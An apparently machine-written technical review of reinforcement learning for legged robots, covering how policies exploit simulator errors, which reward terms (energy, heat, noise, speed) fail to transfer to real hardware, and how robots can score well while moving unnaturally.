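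Constraints as Terminations checks every step and accounts for the size of the violation, but Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that the best policy will generally keep violating soft limits a little whenever the gain in reward exceeds the expected loss. A hard limit removes this trade-off only during training, and Kordos and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee once the robot is running. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) builds in the limits through an optimisation step, so engineers can set different limits for training and deployment. For torque, the simplest safeguard is still a clamp in the motor controller, which caps the command whatever the policy has learned.

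## How do policies exploit errors in the simulator?

A clamp in the motor controller protects the motor, but it can't make a gait work on the real robot if the gait earned its reward only because the simulated physics was wrong. Engineers call such behaviour a simulator exploit. The Go2 policy that exceeded its operating limits on 53% of steps is one example, although Kordos and colleagues don't identify the error behind it.

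### Why training finds the errors

Every simulator has errors, and training favours motions whose return the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 gaits would each earn a return of 100 on the real robot, and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The gait with the highest simulated return will score about 116 in simulation but only 100 on the robot. Reinforcement learning also keeps changing the gait in whichever direction raises the simulated return, which can lead far from ordinary walking. A simulator's accuracy on ordinary walking is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the motions a policy ends up using.

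*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme case. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings to predict a robot's next state. The audit rebuilt such simulators for ANYmal D from 10,000 recorded steps that included no falls. They were accurate on recordings kept out of training, but policies trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes in an ordinary physics simulator. In the learned simulators, the same policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. Because the networks had no examples of falling, they almost never predicted it, so a policy could move in ways that would topple a real robot without losing reward.

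### Free energy and free movement

Hand-written physics engines have smaller errors, but search still finds them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve simulated creatures. An evolutionary algorithm copies the best-scoring candidates with random changes, so it favors candidates that exploit simulator errors, much as reinforcement learning does.

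| Goal | What evolved | Error it used |
|---|---|---|
| Swim | creatures that twitched small body parts and moved at unrealistic speed | numerical errors that grow with fast motion |
| Jump | creatures that knocked two of their own corners together and shot upwards | a bug in the collision code |
| Cross the ground | soft robots of a few cells that vibrated and drifted along | time steps so long that cells sank into the ground |
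| Walk around walls in a video game | robots that wiggled up the walls | a bug in the game engine |

The simulated swimmers in Karl Sims's work in the 1990s gained energy from the Euler method, which moves each body at its current speed for one time step and then updates the speed. For a mass on a spring, a simple model of a swinging limb, this multiplies the energy by 1 + (2πfΔt)² at every step, where f is the frequency and Δt is the length of the step. With one-millisecond steps, the energy of a limb that swings once a second grows by about 4% per second, while that of a limb that shakes ten times a second grows about fifty-fold. Most robot simulators now use a variant without this steady gain.

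The soft robots exploited a different error. Their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, and evolution reduced the number of cells until the steps were long enough for the lowest cells to pass into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out. To prevent this, the researchers added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set its time step.

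A rough calculation shows how much energy such a push can give a walking robot. Rudin and colleagues simulate ANYmal in time steps of 0.005 seconds, so a foot descending at 2 m/s travels 1 cm per step. If the simulated ground acts as a spring of 20,000 N/m and first responds when the foot is 1 cm deep, the spring returns 1 joule that the motors never supplied. Twenty such contacts a second would supply 20 watts, more than the A1 used for walking. Damping and early contact detection remove most of this energy, but either can be set badly.

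Fast tapping can also avoid friction, because a foot slides freely while it carries no load. This happens on real floors too, so it exploits a simulator error only if the simulated motors can shake the foot faster than real ones can.

Some simulator errors come from deliberate simplifications. To speed up contact calculations, Rudin and colleagues gave ANYmal collision shapes only for its feet, shanks, knees and base. Its simulated thighs could therefore pass through the edge of a stair without penalty, though the team doesn't report a policy that exploited this.

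Other errors come from rules that the designers wrote. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Seekers earned 1 at each step when they could see any hider and −1 otherwise. Hiders built shelters from boxes and locked the ramps far away, which the researchers expected to be the last strategy. After 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulation let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it carried the box with it. Hiders then learned to lock every box first. Baker and colleagues note that agents also exploited inaccuracies in the physics, but give no details of those cases.

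### Motors that are too strong

The best evidence from real robots concerns motors. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply. The faster it spins, the less voltage remains to drive current, so the available torque falls, eventually to zero. A simulator that caps torque and speed separately does not model this drop in torque. With the limits that Kordos and colleagues set for the Go2, a simulated joint can deliver 20 Nm at 25 rad/s, or 500 watts, even if a real motor could not.

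*Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) compared policies trained with and without a combined torque-speed limit. The two began to differ above 3.5 m/s, where the unlimited policy used torques that the motors could not produce. When the unlimited policy ran on the real robot, the gap between its simulated and actual reward grew with speed, and the robot fell at 5 m/s. Replaying this policy in simulation with the limit switched on also lowered its reward, so the problem can be detected without a robot.

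The usual torque-speed limit can still allow too much torque at a sprint. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng et al., 2026) includes two further losses. The motor's own current uses up part of the voltage at high speed, and each additional amp adds less torque as the motor's magnetic parts saturate. BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped, reached a top speed of 11.0 m/s without a torque-speed limit, 11.7 m/s with the usual simplified limit and 12.4 m/s with the refined one. The refined limit allows the least torque at high speed, yet it produced the fastest robot, presumably because the policy learned to run with the torque it would actually have.

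### The fish that flutters

In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trace an exploit step by step. Their soft robotic fish has one motor that bends its tail. To keep training fast, they used a fluid model that calculates thrust from the tail's instantaneous speed, which is proportional to amplitude times frequency. In this model, a stroke a quarter of the size at four times the frequency gives the same thrust. The model leaves out vortex shedding, which produces much of a real tail's thrust.

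When a policy could set the motor angle directly, it learned to flutter the tail in small, fast strokes. Capping the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made the strokes even smaller and faster. The flutter was hard to see in the tail's angle because the tail barely moved, but it showed up when the team split the tail's velocity into frequencies. In the recordings used to fit the fluid model, 92% of the velocity signal's power was below 4 Hz. For the fluttering policy, only 44% was, so most of its motion was at frequencies where nobody had checked the model.

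They prevented the flutter by restricting the actions. The policy sets the frequency, offset and shape of a rhythmic signal, and the frequency is capped. This policy kept 97% of the power below 4 Hz. In an outdoor pool, the real fish came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 fixed targets without any retraining. But the team never ran the fluttering policy on the fish, so they showed that it left the tested range, not that it would have failed in water. The restriction also kept the fish from turning tightly enough to reach any of four targets to the side and rear.

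### Reward terms that invite exploits and terms that block them

A reward for speed with no penalty for effort most clearly encourages a policy to exploit simulator errors, because any error that adds speed also adds reward. A tiny penalty is hardly better. Tao and colleagues penalise joint power with a weight of 0.000001, so using 10 kilowatts reduces the reward by 0.01, while perfect speed tracking earns 1. Their set-up has to rely on the motor model to prevent these exploits.

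A substantial effort penalty blocks exploits that need motor work, such as running with impossible torque. It does nothing to stop a policy from exploiting energy created by simulator errors, and may even encourage this, since the robot can gain that energy without a penalty. This fits the Go2 policy without operating limits, which exploited the simulator despite a heavy energy penalty.

Smoothness penalties differ in how they treat the fish's small, fast flutters and large, slow strokes. Maloney and colleagues' reward penalises the size of the action, and a penalty on the size of the motor angle would favour the flutters. The common action-rate penalty would barely distinguish the two, because it depends mainly on amplitude times frequency. At 50 decisions a second, it is almost the same for a 1.5 Hz stroke and a 6 Hz flutter a quarter the size. The second-difference penalty is about 15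 times as large for the flutter.

Policies can also exploit terms that count foot contacts. The simulator reduces each contact to a yes or no, so a foot that brushes the floor can count as much as one that supports the robot. A policy might then collect a reward for standing on one foot without shifting the robot's weight. Force-based terms are harder to exploit this way, but they depend more on accurate simulated forces.

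### Better models and what they leave out

The direct remedy is to correct the simulator's physics. *Impedance Matching* (2024) moves the joints of the real and simulated robots back and forth over a range of frequencies, then adjusts the simulated motor settings until the two robots respond alike. This also captures effects outside the motor, such as belt friction, which motor models usually omit. The small quadruped Mini-Cheetah performed a running jump with a policy trained in the adjusted simulator.

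Such measurements cover only the motions that someone thought to test, and a policy may settle on others. Corrections made after the fact have the same weakness, because each removes only an error that someone has noticed. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used evolutionary search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. Patches to robot simulators have the same limit, though these simulators are much better tested than that model.

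### Randomised physics and random torques

Domain randomisation makes an exploit less reliable if the exploit depends on one exact value, such as a friction coefficient. Sensor noise can have a similar effect. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports that adding 1 mm of random noise to the observed object positions improved transfer for a robot arm inserting a rod into a hole, because the policy learned to aim again after a miss. Across the paper's tasks, policies that grasped cleanly transferred better than those that relied on quirks of simulated contact.

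Randomisation can't remove an error that every simulated copy shares. Varying the fish's fluid coefficients by 20% changes how much thrust a given tail speed produces, but a flutter and a stroke at the same speed still produce equal thrust. Cha and colleagues explain more generally that changing any simulator parameter has the same effect as adding an extra torque at the joints that depends on the robot's state, and that the simulator's equations restrict which torques are possible. For example, if the simulator models joints as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make them springy.

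Torque-space perturbation addresses this problem by disturbing TOCABI's joint torques with randomly generated neural networks. The network gets new random weights each episode and also applies forces to the robot's body. It has no constant offset, so it doesn't disturb a robot at rest in its default pose. The disturbance depends on how the robot moves, as friction in a gearbox does.

The policies were trained in Isaac Gym, then tested in the MuJoCo simulator with errors absent from training. The table shows the policies' average speed when commanded to move at 0.8 m/s.

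| Training method | Unchanged joints | Springs of 250 Nm/rad added to the joints |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random torques unrelated to the robot's state | 0.72 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Torque-space perturbation | 0.83 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

On soft, uneven ground with altered feet, all three policies trained with ordinary randomisation fell within six seconds, while all three trained with the new method stayed up for the full minute. The new method is more robust here, though the baseline was already walking at half the commanded speed before the springs were added.

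A robust policy can still exploit errors in the simulator. The random weights are as likely to produce a helpful torque as a hindering one, so the disturbances cancel out on average. An exploit that needs precise timing will probably stop working. But a steady error that helps the robot, such as a motor that is always too strong, still increases reward on average, so the policy can keep using it.

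### Replaying a policy in a second simulator

Running a finished policy in a different physics engine, as Cha and colleagues did, takes little effort and needs no hardware. It catches contact exploits well because engines calculate contact forces differently, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the other.

Replaying a policy in a second physics engine is less reliable for catching policies that exploit errors in the motor model, because engineers usually build both simulations from the same description of the robot. If that description omits the torque-speed limit, a policy that depends on impossible torque will pass. A failed replay can also be a false alarm, since the second engine has errors of its own.

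The most useful replays add a specific piece of physics that training left out. Cha and colleagues added springs and soft ground, Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay, and the 2023 running study added a motor limit. The drop in performance shows how much the policy relied on that omission. But an engineer has to suspect the right omission in advance, and the swimmers, the surfers and the flutter all surprised the people who built their simulators.

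## Which reward terms fail to carry over to the real robot?

A policy can earn a high reward in a simulator with accurate physics and still drain the battery or stomp loudly on the real robot. In that case, a reward term is at fault. It may measure a proxy for what the engineer wants, such as mechanical power instead of battery power, or it may require a quantity that the simulator or the robot can't provide.

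### Mechanical power and battery power

A motor that holds a load in place does no mechanical work, but it needs current to produce the torque, and the current heats its windings in proportion to the square of the torque. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured this on a Unitree Go2. The power drawn from its battery, in watts, is close to

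P = 43.9 + 0.494 Σ τ² + Σ τq̇

The first term of the formula is the 43.9 W the robot uses at rest. The middle term is the heat in the motors at 25 °C, and its coefficient is 3.7 times smaller for the calf joints, which have extra gearing. The last term is signed mechanical power. During walking, the formula was typically off by 3.4 W.

The table applies it to the three joints from the energy penalty comparison, each at 10 Nm, and leaves out the power used at rest.

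| Joint | Signed mechanical power | Absolute mechanical power | Heat | Battery power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 5 rad/s | 50 W | 50 W | 49 W | 99 W |
| Braking at 5 rad/s | −50 W | 50 W | 49 W | −1 W |
| Holding still | 0 | 0 | 49 W | 49 W |
| Total | 0 | 100 W | 148 W | 148 W |

An absolute-power penalty is zero for the holding joint and high for the braking joint, but on this robot the holding joint should be penalized more. Copper's resistance also rises by 0.39% per degree, so the same torque produces 24% more heat at 85 °C than at 25 °C.

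Holding torque can heat a motor quickly. Disney's Olaf, a walking robot, has a heavy head on small neck motors. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) ran a policy without a temperature term while the robot looked up and slowly turned its head, and one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds.

### Putting the losses in the reward

Heat and mechanical power are both measured in watts, so an engineer who knows the motors can add them without choosing a relative weight. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) did this for ANYmal and two other quadrupeds in *Towards bridging the gap*, calculating the heat from each motor's resistance, gear ratio and torque constant. By their data, a hip motor on Tytan, a 52 kg research robot, produces about 0.095 W of heat per squared newton-metre of torque, a fifth of the Go2's figure.

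Assumptions about recovering braking power also differ between robots. Bjelonic and colleagues assume that Tytan recovers 30% of its net braking power and ANYmal none, whereas the Go2 formula counts all net braking power as returned to the battery.

Their reward has only four terms:

- velocity tracking, worth up to 0.4 per step
- energy, at −0.00016 per watt, divided by 1 plus the square of the commanded speed
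- collisions, at −1
- foot speed at touchdown, at −0.1

A robot that uses 230 W to walk at 1 m/s loses about 0.02 in reward, or 5% of the tracking reward. The reward has no penalty on action rate, torque or joint acceleration, which Bjelonic and colleagues credit to their motor model. They fitted that model to about 20 seconds of recordings with the legs swinging in the air.

On a running track, ANYmal D had a total cost of transport of 1.27, compared with 1.86 for ANYmal C in the team's earlier tests. The part due to locomotion was 0.53, down from 1.12. This is good evidence that a four-term reward can produce an efficient walk, but it doesn't show how much the energy term contributed, because the robots and motor models also differed and the newer test took place at 10 °C instead of 26 °C.

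### Learning from the battery's own readings

A formula can miss losses in the electronics. Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, replaced it with a network trained on measured battery current. The Tsinghua-led team started from a Unitree Go1 policy trained on an ordinary walking reward, then repeated this cycle four times:

1. Run policies on the real robot and record joint torques, joint speeds and battery current.
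2. Train a network to predict the current from the torques and speeds.
3. Continue training the policy in simulation, with the predicted current as a penalty.
4. Test the six most promising policies on the robot, and start the next cycle from the best one or from the original.

The current network is reliable only near the motions in its training data, and a policy could exploit its errors. Nai and colleagues therefore penalised policies for differing greatly from their starting policy. The four cycles used 384,000 real samples, or a little over two hours of data at 50 readings a second.

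For comparison, they fine-tuned the same policy with a standard formula for mechanical power plus heat and also tested 24 of the resulting policies on the robot. The table shows how much less power the best policies used than the original policy. "Net" excludes the power drawn when the motors are idle.

| Speed | Formula, net | Learned model, net | Learned model, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 11.8% | 28.4% | 19.6% |
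| 0.8 m/s | 6.2% | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| 1.1 m/s | 5.0% | 24.2% | 19.4% |

The formula's predicted savings correlated negatively with the measured ones, and many policies that should have saved power used more.

A calibrated formula might have done much better than Nai and colleagues' formula, which used given motor constants and never let a motor's power fall below zero. Ségas and colleagues' formula for the Go2 has the same components and fits measured power closely, but they fitted its heat coefficient to the battery readings and counted recovered braking energy. Unlike Nai and colleagues' formula, the learned model also had repeated feedback from the robot. Nai and colleagues' tests covered one robot on flat ground.

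### When one motor overheats

Penalising total power can also fail to prevent a single motor from overheating. A Go2 shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C, so an efficient gait can still end early if it overloads one joint. Penalising temperature directly works poorly, because a 10 W difference in heating changes a motor's temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, about the length of a training episode.

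Ségas and colleagues instead penalise the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. The same 10 W changes this temperature by about 20 °C. At every step, a small thermal model calculates these final temperatures from the last second of torques and joint speeds, and the penalty concentrates on the hottest motors. Because the model includes cooling by airflow, a policy could lower its predicted temperatures by moving faster than commanded, so the team used the commanded speed in the model instead of the actual one.

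With a 5 kg payload at 1 m/s, the real robot walked for 174 minutes using the policy trained with the thermal term, until its battery ran out. A baseline policy overheated after 19 minutes. Power fell from 244 W with the baseline to 142 W with the thermal term. However, a squared-torque penalty is a better simple alternative than this baseline. In simulation, the hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C with the baseline, 80 °C with the strongest squared-torque penalty that still allowed walking, and 72 °C with the thermal term. The team did not run the squared-torque version on the robot.

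Rewards based on the motors' present temperature can make a robot too cautious. The policy in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) kept the motors cool under a 3 kg payload, but the robot walked cautiously even when they were cold, which hindered it on steep slopes and stairs.

### Impact force and noise

Common simulators don't model sound, and their impact forces are unreliable. Suppose a foot with an effective mass of 0.5 kg hits the ground at 1 m/s. If the simulator stops it in one 5-millisecond time step, the average force is 100 N. With a 1-millisecond step, it is 500 N. The real force depends on the sole and the floor. The foot's speed just before contact is 1 m/s in every case, so a penalty on that speed should transfer better than one on force.

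An energy term can make footfalls heavier because slowing the foot with the motors uses current, while letting the floor stop it does not. Bjelonic and colleagues added their touchdown term for this reason. It uses the foot's highest speed over the last three control steps, presumably because the foot may already have stopped when the simulator registers the contact.

Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, tested the link between foot speed and sound on aibo, Sony's robot dog. Their reward penalises squared foot contact speed, with a weight that rises from 5 to 25 once the robot can walk. With the full penalty from the start, aibo did not learn to walk. Average contact speed in simulation fell from 0.417 to 0.123 m/s, which cuts the foot's kinetic energy by a factor of about 11. On the real robot, the policy was quieter than an ordinary learned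 policy and both of Sony's controllers, as measured by a microphone in the head.

Quietness made the robot less capable on slopes. The loudest policy climbed the steepest slope, 7 degrees, and the quietest policy did worst.

Müller and colleagues penalise the change in Olaf's vertical foot speed between simulation steps. They had to cap this term because the physics engine can produce huge speed changes when it resolves a contact, which can destabilise the critic. With the term, the average sound level over a five-minute run fell by 13.5 decibels, or to about a fifth of the sound pressure.

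In *QuietWalk*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the vertical force on each foot from joint motion alone, using data from a real humanoid with force-sensing insoles. The reward penalises the sum of the squared predicted forces. At 1.2 m/s, the robot was 7.17 decibels quieter than with an ordinary learned policy, but 4.17 decibels louder than with the manufacturer's controller.

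The squared-force term also penalises the robot for supporting its own weight. When a 35 kg robot stands on one foot, that foot carries 343 N, and the penalty is twice what it would be with 172 N on each of two feet. The term therefore favours keeping both feet down, which may be one reason why Hu and colleagues had to raise the term's coefficient gradually. The insoles also recorded only 50 readings a second, so they could miss the peak of an impact that lasts a few milliseconds.

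### Speed, which the robot can't measure directly

The velocity-tracking term needs the speed of the robot's body, which a real robot can only estimate. This doesn't affect the reward if all training takes place in simulation, but it becomes a problem when engineers want to continue training on the robot or score it there without external cameras.

In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters replace measured speed with acceleration, which the robot's inertial sensor supplies. The commanded speed becomes a goal acceleration g of at most 0.75 m/s², and the main term is

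r = a(2g − a) / 0.75²

where a is the measured acceleration, and both values are smoothed over about a quarter of a second. A robot that stands still earns exactly zero. With g at its maximum, half the goal acceleration earns 0.75 and the full goal earns 1. Unlike a narrow tracking kernel, the term rises steeply from the first movement.

Acceleration averages zero at a steady walk, so a second term rewards holding the right speed. The robot estimates that speed by summing its accelerations over time.

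The G1 and T1 learned to walk from about 13 minutes of simulated experience and fell about 440 times in training. That was 81% fewer falls than with a version that had softer joint control and no mirrored training data, which fell over 2,000 times on average. With that version, the robot learned to walk within 83 minutes in only half of the runs.

Both versions used the reward, so that comparison doesn't measure its benefit. Bohlinger and Peters did not compare it with an ordinary velocity reward. They also simulated a perfect sensor, and expect errors to accumulate on a real robot. For example, if the robot misjudges its tilt by 1 degree, gravity adds a false acceleration of 0.17 m/s², which adds up to 2 m/s over a 12-second episode, four times the commanded speed. Even 440 falls would be a lot for real hardware.

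### Caution from randomisation

Wide domain randomisation can make a policy too cautious on the real robot even when every reward term is sound. The robot then often takes short steps with bent knees. Cha and colleagues describe choosing the randomisation range as a balance between generalisation and performance.

Walking with bent knees takes more torque, which produces more heat. In a trot, each supporting leg of ANYmal carries about 260 N. The knee needs 39 Nm if it is 15 cm from the line of force, but only 13 Nm at 5 cm, which produces a ninth of the heat. Bjelonic and colleagues trained without randomising the robot's dynamics and say that this allowed straighter knees, though they didn't train the same reward with randomisation for comparison. Ségas and colleagues' policy also walked upright, even though payloads varied from 0 to 5 kg in training, so moderate randomisation doesn't force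 a crouch if the reward penalises heat strongly enough.

Policies that try to infer the robot's properties while walking can also be cautious. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), one such policy trained over a wide range of properties kept its balance under a 15 kg payload, but it tracked commands less accurately and efficiently than a policy adapted to the target robot.

When Watanabe and colleagues tripled the maximum terrain height in training, aibo climbed slopes about as well as the loud baseline, but its steps became louder again.

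Too wide a range of randomisation can make a policy overly cautious, which can look like the effect of penalties that are too strong. In that case, lowering the penalties may bring back shaking without restoring speed. A better test is to retrain with the same reward weights and a narrower range. If the robot then moves freely in simulation, the range was the main cause.

### Tracing a gap to a term

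To find the faulty term, engineers can give the simulated and real robots the same sequence of commands, as Bjelonic and colleagues did with a 90-second recording from Tytan. The same code should then calculate every unweighted reward term from both logs, in physical units. Engineers also need to directly measure what they care about, such as battery current, sound or motor temperature.

If a term's value differs between the simulation and robot logs, the simulated motion or forces are probably wrong, and changing the term's weight would only hide the error. If the values agree but direct measurements on the robot show a bad result, the term is a poor proxy for what it is meant to control. For example, if mechanical power is low in both logs but battery current is high, the motors are probably drawing current to hold torque, which mechanical power doesn't capture when the joints are still.

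Ségas and colleagues' results make it possible to separate errors in the thermal model from errors in the simulation. When they checked the model against real robots, using measured torques, its average error was below 1 °C. The final temperatures it predicted from recorded walking were higher than those it predicted from simulated walking, by 0.8 °C without a payload and by 4.6 °C with 5 kg. Since the model is accurate, most of the 4.6 °C gap probably comes from how the simulated robot carries weight.

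Logs must use the same units and definitions to be comparable. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) had to divide the robot's calf torque readings by a gear ratio before comparing them with readings from the other joints. That ratio is about 1.9 on the Go2, so leaving it out would make the calf motors' heat look 3.7 times too large.

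The battery, motors and surroundings also change during a test, so Nai and colleagues switched between the old and new policies every 80 seconds on the same robot to expose both to these changes. Some reward terms can't be measured on the real robot because it lacks the sensor. Adding a sensor temporarily is often enough, and Hu and colleagues' robot needed its insoles only until the force network was trained.

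## How can a robot score well and still move unnaturally?

A robot can move in a way nobody wanted even when a reward term has the same value in simulation and on the robot. Success can mean earning a high return, completing the task, or moving in a way the designer would accept, and a policy often succeeds by one measure but fails by another. Khandelwal and Gupta's quadruped tracked its commands worst in the run with the highest reward. Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal followed its commands while dragging a leg.

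### Odd gaits in the early benchmarks

Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, and its reward is essentially its forward speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a run in which the robot learned to move forward on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, then discovered that one hard push produced a backflip, which earned a little more. Once it regularly landed on its back, wriggling along was easier to learn than getting up and running.

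Irpan classes this as a local optimum, because the robot would have earned more by running on its feet. Exploiting the reward is a different problem, because better exploration can get a robot out of a local optimum but would only make it better at exploiting the reward. Irpan retells a second-hand story in which a researcher wanted a simulated hand to hammer in a nail and rewarded it for driving the nail in, but the hand punched the nail instead. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

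Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, seem to have met both problems. They trained a simulated humanoid mainly on forward speed, with a small torque penalty and a bonus for not falling. It often learned what they call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits", and the gait varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. Some runs learned more slowly or ended with a lower reward, which suggests a local optimum. Others scored just as well, so the reward did not favor one gait over another.

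Mania and colleagues showed how common unnatural gaits are by training humanoids with 100 random seeds. Some hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl, mostly on seeds that learned slowly. Most teams at the time used three to six seeds and could easily have missed these gaits.

A learning curve can rise even when the robot moves unnaturally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes a simulated swimmer that can settle into curling up and flailing. The swimmer's learning curve then looks like successful training, and only a video replay shows that it isn't swimming.

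### High scores and low ratings in 2026

Newer algorithms and automatically written rewards have not removed the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for automated searches in which a language model writes and revises the reward.

Two of the researchers then rated 257 clips of the trained policies on two five-point scales, one for completion and one for naturalness. Naturalness meant how closely the behaviour matched the rater's expectations of how the robot should do the task.

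The clearest failures came from the walking and crawling tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. HumanoidBench has its own hand-written reward, which combines posture, forward speed up to 1 m/s and low control effort. The team calls this the reference reward and hides it from the model that writes new rewards. Of 67 policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters gave all nine a naturalness score of 2 or less. The robots flailed frantically. Across both tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence.

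The nine policies had trained on rewards written by a language model, so those rewards produced the flailing. The reference reward did not penalize it. Most of the search methods also used the reference reward to choose which candidates to keep, which would favour any policy that exploited its gaps.

To rule out a quirk of training, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the learned policies. The backwards hop can score well because an upright body moving at 1 m/s can satisfy posture and speed terms whichever way it faces.

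Rocking probably scores well because the reward depends on speed at each step, not distance covered. A body that lunges forward at 1 m/s half the time can collect half the speed reward without going anywhere. The 75% threshold may also be lower than it sounds. HumanoidBench counts a return of 700 over 1,000 steps as success, so if the threshold is 75% of that return, a policy needs only about 0.53 per step out of a possible 1.

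The team's two search methods scored best overall in the benchmark comparison, but even they didn't consistently produce successful and natural behaviour on HumanoidBench or Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks.

### The care robot

One Assistax task is to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A policy from the study scored well on the reference reward, yet at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kN. That is roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

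The Assistax reference reward already contains contact-force terms, so a missing term doesn't explain the problem. A brief force spike may lower the total reward only slightly when the sum covers 1,000 steps. For a robot that touches people, this is a strong argument for a hard limit on force instead of a penalty. Assistax also has a separate reward meant to represent human preferences, and the policy scored poorly on it, so a second measure could have caught the problem.

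Someone watching the robot would probably have missed the problem. On the Assistax tasks, raters gave an average completion score of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark's own measure gave 0.24. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target.

### How far to trust the ratings

The two raters agreed more about completion than about naturalness. The rank correlation between their scores, which would be 1 if they ranked the clips in the same order, was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. Both samples were small, with 24 shared clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, and the true correlation for naturalness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

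By other measures, the raters agreed more about naturalness than about completion. They gave identical scores to 53% of the shared clips for naturalness and 42% for completion, and the average gap between their scores was slightly smaller for naturalness. If most scores are near the bottom of the scale, two raters can match often and still rank the few remaining clips differently. The evidence that people disagree about naturalness is therefore modest.

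Both raters were authors of the study. The software hid which method had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was for. A single language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote every reward, and another model might make different mistakes. All nine high-scoring policies moved unnaturally, but nine is a small sample. Even if the true rate were only 72%, all nine would move unnaturally about one time in 20.

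None of this casts much doubt on the main finding. Flailing and hopping backwards are obviously unnatural, and the scripted policies prove, independently of the ratings, that the reward allows odd movement. The ratings are weaker evidence about manipulation, where raters reported high confidence in only 60% of their naturalness scores on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax.

Outside raters would make such results stronger. *PAMoR* (2026), a method that generates emotionally expressive motion for the Unitree G1, used twelve raters who had no link to the project and didn't know its hypotheses. Comparing two clips may be easier than scoring one. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) showed people pairs of videos and asked which looked more human-like. The raters chose real human behaviour 74% of the time it appeared, and an agent trained on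 reward alone with the SAC algorithm 14% of the time. They chose the best agent, which used human demonstrations, 71% of the time.

### Is "natural" the right test?

An unfamiliar gait may suit a robot whose body differs from an animal's. A dog's gallop depends on a flexible spine, which most four-legged robots lack. Fu and colleagues' A1 robot bounced on all four feet at 1.5 m/s because their reward favoured low energy use, but a rater who expected a gallop might have marked it down. Some of Heess and colleagues' odd humanoid gaits received as much reward as the ordinary ones.

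Naturalness ratings may also partly reflect whether the robot completed the task. Across the 214 clips that the two BIRD researchers rated on both scales, naturalness and completion had a rank correlation of 0.83. Successful policies may move more naturally, but raters may also find it hard to call a failed attempt natural.

Natural-looking motion matters most when a robot works near people. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people found robots with human-like motion more predictable, more trustworthy and easier to work with. That research also suggests that perceived naturalness depends on speed and force as well as on the path. Looking natural matters much less for a robot that inspects pipes at night, and its designer should care more about wear, energy and falls.

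A rating is therefore most useful as a warning. If raters call a gait unnatural, an engineer should find out whether the motion wastes energy, strains the robot or endangers someone, or whether it only looks strange, which is a matter of taste.

### Motion data instead of style terms

Designers usually write style terms by hand, so they have to know in advance which odd movements to exclude. Peng and colleagues, for example, reward straight knees in stance and coordinated arm and leg swing. Recorded motion from people or animals can replace many such terms because it shows the desired movement directly.

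The most direct method is an imitation reward. Engineers first convert the recording into poses that the robot can reach, a step called retargeting. The reward compares the robot's pose with the converted one at every moment of the clip, usually through tracking kernels like those for speed, and is highest when the two match.

An imitation reward can allow the wrong behaviour. If it compares only the pose of the limbs relative to the body, walking forwards and marching on the spot get nearly the same reward. Zeng and colleagues therefore require the robot to follow the whole recorded motion in space, including the path of the body.

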